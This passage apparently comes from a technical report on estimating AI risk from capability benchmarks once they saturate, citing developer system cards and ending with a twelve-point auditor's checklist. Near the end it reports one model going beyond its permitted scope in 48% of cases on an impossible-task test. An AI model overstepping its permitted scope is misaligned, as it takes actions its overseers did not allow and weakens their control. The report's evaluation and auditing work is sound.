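| Limit the slope above 5 to between zero and 1.5 times the slope below | 0.15% to 1.4% |
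| Assume only that risk never falls with capability | 0.091% to 100% |

The table includes the first row because earlier forecasts may have used that method, and readers should be able to see how much its result differs from the others. A reasonable headline for this example would be "between 0.15% and 1.4%", followed by the assumption about the slope. The last row also belongs in the report because it shows how little we can conclude from the data without that assumption.

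A developer often needs one number for a decision. If underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it, the upper end of the range is a better choice than the middle. Whoever sets the policy should make that choice openly, before seeing the result.

### When benchmarks stop giving an upper bound

Developers have mostly used capability tests to show that a model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They argue that the model fails certain tasks, and that nobody could cause the harm in question with a model that fails them. Once a model saturates the test, they can no longer claim that it fails those tasks.

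By early 2026 some safety researchers were arguing that fixed benchmarks were losing this use altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved more than 80% of METR's tasks. Harder tests are possible but expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars, and models might master the tasks before the test is finished.

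ARC-AGI-3 shows that people can still build a test that every frontier model fails, and such a test sets an upper bound on the ability it measures. But GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% a little over five months after the benchmark launched. The bound was also of little use for safety while it lasted. Opus 4.6 failed nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game even though METR estimated at the time that it could complete half of all 12-hour software tasks. Failure at unfamiliar games is not definite evidence that a model can't hack, so a safety argument would also have needed evidence linking the two.

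OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its published document about the model's testing, that its standard tests of disallowed content "had become relatively saturated". It now relies on a harder set built from cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary traffic.

These tests measure a safety outcome, so their saturation affects the dependent variable in a risk regression. Replacing them requires the same overlap as replacing a capability test, and OpenAI does list earlier models beside the new one. But the way it chose the cases may bias the comparison. Some of the old models' failures were probably due to chance and wouldn't recur on a new set of similar cases, so the old models tend to look worse on this set than they are. A new model that wasn't used to select the cases isn't subject to this bias, so it may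 look like a bigger improvement than it is.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a similar break. The company improved its automated safety tests and says the results aren't directly comparable with earlier cards. It reports only the differences from Gemini 3 Pro, so readers can compare those two models but can't easily build a longer series.

Anthropic replaced tests with judgement after Opus 4.6 maxed out its evaluations for a critical level of research automation, which had ruled out that capability in earlier models. It then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only colleague, and they said no. Even a unanimous sample of 16 is consistent with about 17% of similar researchers disagreeing. The larger problems are that the respondents work for the developer and that their answer has no position on a capability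 scale, so a regression could use it only as a rough upper bound.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. A model that stays below the alert threshold needs no further argument that it is below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the company did additional testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found more cyber capability than before but still judged the model to be below the critical level. Once models pass the alert threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the decision depends on how thorough the additional tests are.

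A developer can also stop trying to rule the capability out. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as having high cyber capability under its own framework and added monitoring, access controls and blocking of higher-risk requests. The variation that matters is then in safeguards rather than capability, so the risk regression needs terms for safeguards.

The problem had worsened by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates" the hardest tier of FrontierMath at 98%, ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% and ExploitBench at 100%. The same page describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Because the capability scores are at or near their ceilings and the misbehaviour rate is at its floor, these results are almost useless for estimating a slope for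 the newest model.

### An auditor's checklist

An auditor who reviews a risk estimate based on capability scores can ask for the following.

1. The score of every model in the regression next to the benchmark's practical ceiling and floor, with the number of models within noise of either.
2. The evidence for that ceiling, such as an expert review of the questions that the best models get wrong.
3. The full version record for each score. Two scores with different software or reasoning effort count as two different measurements.
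4. The treatment of each model at the ceiling or floor, and the fitted slope under at least two other treatments.
5. The list of models that took both the old and the new benchmark, with their scores on each. If none scores in the middle range of both, no conversion is valid.
6. The predicted risk of each overlapping model before and after the swap, with ceiling repairs shown separately.
7. Any indicator variable for benchmark version, release date or developer. The auditor should check whether its column matches another one, exactly or nearly.
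8. Every threshold that refers to a score, wherever it appears, and the date on which someone last converted it.
9. The archived copy of each earlier regression, and how its forecasts compare with the incidents that followed.
10. The highest capability with both an exact reading and an incident count, and how many months of progress separate it from the forecast.
11. For each claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the tasks it failed and the reason why the harm requires them.
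12. For each evaluation that the developer calls saturated, what replaced it, who chose the replacement, and whether earlier models took it too.
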